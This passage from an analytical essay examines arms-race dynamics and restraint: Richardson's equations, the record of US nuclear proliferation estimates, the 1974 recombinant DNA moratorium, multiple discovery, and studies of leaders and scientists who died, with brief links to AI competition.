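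These replies are reasonable, but they undermine his first piece of advice. If the scientists were right to act without good evidence of a German sprint, then high confidence cannot be a requirement for acting. In the earlier worked example, a chance of just over 20 per cent was enough to justify a sprint. The argument still gives people a strong reason to look for evidence, and to keep looking after the work begins.

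A third reader thought the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield explained that he meant scientists should not promote a sprint merely because it seems inevitable, and should be willing to leave if the race turns out to be imaginary.

### Whether rivals' arms budgets respond to each other

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, gave the theory of action and reaction a mathematical form between the world wars. Let *x* be one country's level of arms and *y* its rival's. Then, each year,

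change in *x* = *k* × *y* − *a* × *x* + *g*

change in *y* = *l* × *x* − *b* × *y* + *h*

Each country adds arms in proportion to its rival's arms (*k* and *l* measure how strongly each reacts) and cuts back in proportion to the burden of its own arms (*a* and *b*). The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead each country to arm even against an unarmed rival.

If both countries have a reaction of 0.3, a burden of 0.5 and a constant of 10, they settle at 50 units of arms each, because 0.3 × 50 − 0.5 × 50 + 10 = 0. Against an unarmed rival, each would settle at 20, so the other side's arms account for 30 of the 50. If both reactions rise to 0.6, both countries keep building until they run out of money or something else stops them. In general, the two sides reach a stable balance if the product of their burdens (*a* × *b*) is greater than the product of their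 reactions (*k* × *l*).

Richardson tested the idea on the years before the First World War, comparing the combined military budgets of France and Russia with those of Germany and Austria-Hungary. The yearly increase in the four countries' total spending grew almost exactly in line with the total itself, as his equations predicted. But he had only four data points, and spending that grew for purely domestic reasons could have produced a similar line.

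A deeper difficulty with later tests is that Richardson never specified exactly what his equations refer to, as Ron Smith explains in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. Before testing them, a researcher has to decide whether *x* means money, missiles or warheads. If the test fails, a defender of the theory can say that the researcher chose the wrong measure.

PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson* reports Smith's view that such models describe the military spending of some pairs of countries well, including India and Pakistan. Smith, Paul Dunne and Eftychia Nikolaidou found much less evidence of the pattern between Greece and Turkey, although they are also neighbours and old rivals.

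*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) extends the equations with a time lag, since no country reacts instantly, and a term for propaganda. In the simple version above, a lag in reacting to the rival changes how quickly the two sides settle but not whether they do. More complex models are more realistic, but they have more numbers to estimate, usually from a few dozen yearly budgets.

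These tests suit long rivalries in which governments revise their budgets every year. A crash programme happens once, so it provides almost no data for them. The equations could be applied to AI companies' spending, but those companies also respond to the same investors, customers and chip prices, so their budgets would rise together even if they ignored one another.

### How often the alarms were right

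According to a chapter in the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, American analysts of Soviet forces almost never considered that Soviet plans might be partly a response to American ones, the kind of reaction Richardson described. They sometimes leaned towards the worst plausible case, because an underestimate could bring defeat while an overestimate would only lead to more forces than the United States needed. If Soviet plans were partly a response, those extra forces also gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more.

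Nuclear weapons offer the best record for checking such estimates, because many countries have considered building them and historians now know much about which ones tried. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount compared American estimates with what later became known about 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build a bomb. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of their study, found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than underestimated them or got them right. It attributed this mainly to the influence of policy on intelligence. By 2010 Montgomery had counted nine overestimates out of 16, according to Koch in *Weapons grade*.

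One of the nine was North Korea. American warnings about a secret uranium enrichment programme had grown louder in 2002, as policy towards the country hardened, and Montgomery doubted them. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker an enrichment plant that they said had 2,000 centrifuges. The plant shows that the score for a secret programme can change years later, though it does not prove that the 2002 warnings were accurate.

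Nicholas Miller reached a more favourable result by scoring individual predictions. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) covers close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. He counted an assessment as correct if it gave an event odds above 50 per cent and the event happened in time, or odds below 50 per cent and it did not. Nearly 80 per cent were correct. He had to leave out another 54 that used words such as "could" or "might", which no outcome can contradict. Percentages in his online appendix give these totals:

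| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of nuclear ambitions that were right | 14 of 32 | 43 of 51 |
| Predictions of no such ambitions that were right | 7 of 11 | 92 of 105 |

In the 1950s more than half the alarms were false. Analysts wrongly expected several American allies, including Italy, Japan and West Germany, to seek nuclear weapons. Only six of the 14 predictions they treated as certain came true, compared with 29 of 31 from 1960 onward. Miller credits the improvement to learning from early failures. President Kennedy's attention and the new spy satellites seem less likely causes, because the improvement came before Kennedy made the subject a priority and the satellites were mostly watching other countries.

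Alexander Bollfrass, who compared American, British and German estimates, disagrees more sharply with Montgomery and Mount. He reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, and that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. Montgomery and Mount look at states that probably wanted a bomb, where estimates are hard. Miller also includes many assessments of countries such as Switzerland and Norway, which analysts got right every time. Suppose that five countries out of 100 are seeking a weapon, and that analysts identify four of them but wrongly suspect eight others. They are right about 91 countries, but only four of their 12 suspicions are correct. Someone deciding whether to join a race needs to know how often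 such suspicions are correct.

Expecting an arms race can distort estimates of a country's nuclear progress. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* examines American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, and concludes that agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they anticipated an arms race. In the 1960s, British and American analysts who were thinking about China's bomb sometimes exaggerated India's progress. But in the early 1970s, the same focus on China led them to underestimate India. They assumed that it would wait for a new threat from China or Pakistan, yet it tested a nuclear device in 1974 without one.

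Overconfidence makes such mistakes harder to catch. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested about 2,000 national security officials and found that statements they rated as 90 per cent likely were true only 58 per cent of the time. He also gave half of one group a question and the other half its reverse, and found a tendency to believe false statements. Two minutes of training substantially reduced the overconfidence, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

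In the earlier example, an official who is 90 per cent sure of a rival's sprint would value a perfect investigation at only 1 unit. If the true chance is 58 per cent, the investigation is worth 4.2. Without more information, sprinting is the better choice at either probability, but the overconfident official is much less likely to ask for any. However, Friedman's questions tested general knowledge about world affairs, and officials may do better on subjects they have studied for years.

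Bollfrass also found that analysts were worse at judging large, complex programmes that had civilian uses. That description fits AI well, so a rival's AI programme may be hard to judge. Analysts did better where international inspectors were present, even if the inspectors only checked the accounts of declared sites.

### Technologies that people held back from

AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace helped to found, has collected examples of technologies that people avoided or delayed even though somebody had good reason to want them. Grace's 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* gives many, including human cloning, the genetic modification of people, and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). In China, a court imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria for decades,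 although the infection kills about half a million people a year.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint is more common than people think. Historians can easily miss a weapon that a government dropped early, because it may leave only a few memoranda rather than factories, budgets and veterans. There are many examples of restraint even with nuclear weapons. Of the 25 states in Montgomery and Mount's count, only ten ever built a bomb, and South Africa later dismantled its own.

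Some of the other 15 stopped for reasons other than restraint. Germany and Japan lost a war, and several others stopped because an ally promised to protect them or threatened to withdraw its protection. But these examples refute the claim that every useful technology inevitably spreads to everyone who could build it.

These cases are weaker evidence about races. Nobody has a complete list of tempting technologies, so nobody can say what share of them people resisted. Most technologies in the collection also gave no country a chance to dominate the others. For example, a government that bans cloning does not have to worry much about a neighbour that allows it. The most useful cases would be technologies that people gave up while they believed a rival was close to a decisive lead, but there are very few.

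The recombinant DNA moratorium is the best-known case of scientists jointly stopping their own work. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents with DNA that could enter a common gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone experiments that could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses.

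The pause lasted about seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart under safety rules. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The American government issued formal guidelines the following year.

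Berg succeeded where Leo Szilárd had failed in 1939, when Frédéric Joliot-Curie rejected Szilárd's proposal. Unlike that proposal, Berg's letter was signed by leaders in the field, including two inventors of the technique, who were giving up experiments of their own. Few laboratories could do the work, most relied on public money, and a conference was already planned to decide what to do next. Scientists had to wait less than a year and could meanwhile carry on with most of their research.

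The moratorium therefore shows that scientists competing for credit can pause together when the pause is short, narrow and led by the people with most to lose, but not that rival states would do the same. While it was in force, the Soviet Union was secretly setting up laboratories to use genetic engineering for weapons, and no outsider could have known whether those laboratories were observing the moratorium.

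### How replaceable inventors are

Good historical examples of individuals acting early against a new technology are scarce. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) looked for attempts to avert an unfamiliar danger, made about fifteen years ahead and before most respected scientists were worried. Of the four it lists, three are Szilárd's and the other is a novel by H. G. Wells. Larger studies have to approach the subject indirectly, by examining what happens when a discoverer, a ruler or a scientist is missing.

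In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus, oxygen and the telephone, that two or more people had made independently. They concluded that inventions become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases and argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries that appeared to be one person's work would soon have been made by somebody else.

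The lists cannot establish how common this is, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. The historian Derek de Solla Price showed how much difference this makes. He imagined 1,000 discoveries waiting to be made and 1,000 scientists, each of whom finds one at random:

| Number of people who make the discovery | Merton's cases | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 368 |
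| One | Not counted | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four or more | 34 | 19 |

Chance alone produces figures close to Merton's. Yet in Price's model, 58 per cent of the discoveries made (368 of 632) have only one discoverer. A long list of multiple discoveries is therefore compatible with most discoveries having depended, for a time, on one person.

By Merton's count, the discoverers were within a year of each other in only about a fifth of multiple discoveries, and ten years or more apart in about a third. A discoverer who kept quiet might therefore have delayed a technology by days or by a decade. Once physicists had heard about fission, keeping quiet about the chain reaction would probably have caused a delay of only days.

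These counts are about ideas, but turning the idea of a chain reaction into a bomb took a government and a huge industrial effort. Even if a physicist who has an idea is easy to replace, the official who obtains the money may not be.

### Rulers and eminent scientists

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken measured how much national leaders affect economic growth. Cause and effect are usually hard to separate when a leader leaves office, because voters may have removed a president over a bad economy, for example. Jones and Olken therefore studied 57 leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so an unusually large change in growth afterwards suggests that the leader had made a difference.

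Jones and Olken found that leaders had large effects on economic growth in autocracies, especially where the ruler faced few constraints, and no clear effect in democracies. A typical difference in quality between leaders changed annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. Their later study compared successful and failed assassination attempts. Autocracies were about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after a successful attempt than after a failed one.

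This makes it more plausible that the Soviet Union would have treated nuclear weapons differently under someone other than Stalin. The study does not show whether another leader's policy would have been better or worse. Leaders may also have more influence over a weapons programme, which can depend on one person's decision, than over economic growth, which depends on millions of people. President Nixon could therefore have had little effect on American economic growth but a large effect on biological weapons. However, a leader cannot always change a weapons programme, as Gorbachev and Yeltsin found.

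Pierre Azoulay and colleagues applied a similar method to scientists. *Superstar Extinction* (2010) followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly or unusually young. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. They had apparently lost a source of ideas that they could not easily replace.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) looked at whole fields after the deaths of 452 such scientists. Collaborators published much less in the dead scientist's field, but people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 per cent more. These outsiders' papers were also more likely than usual to become highly cited. While the scientists were alive, they or their allies seem to have discouraged outsiders from entering the field, often without meaning to.

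If this carries over to dangerous technology, a leading researcher's resignation would slow close colleagues a little and leave room for others with different ideas. It would probably change what the field works on more than how fast it moves. This fits what happened when AI researchers left one company over safety and then strengthened another. But Azoulay and colleagues studied academics who published their results, so newcomers could continue the work after those academics died. Outsiders could not have joined the work at Los Alamos as easily, and losing several senior people there might have delayed it more.

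Studies of deaths also leave out most of what a living dissenter can do. A scientist who resigns can explain why, persuade colleagues to leave, or lobby the government, as the younger atomic scientists did in 1945. The deaths in these studies came one at a time, so the studies cannot show what would happen if half of a laboratory's senior staff left together.
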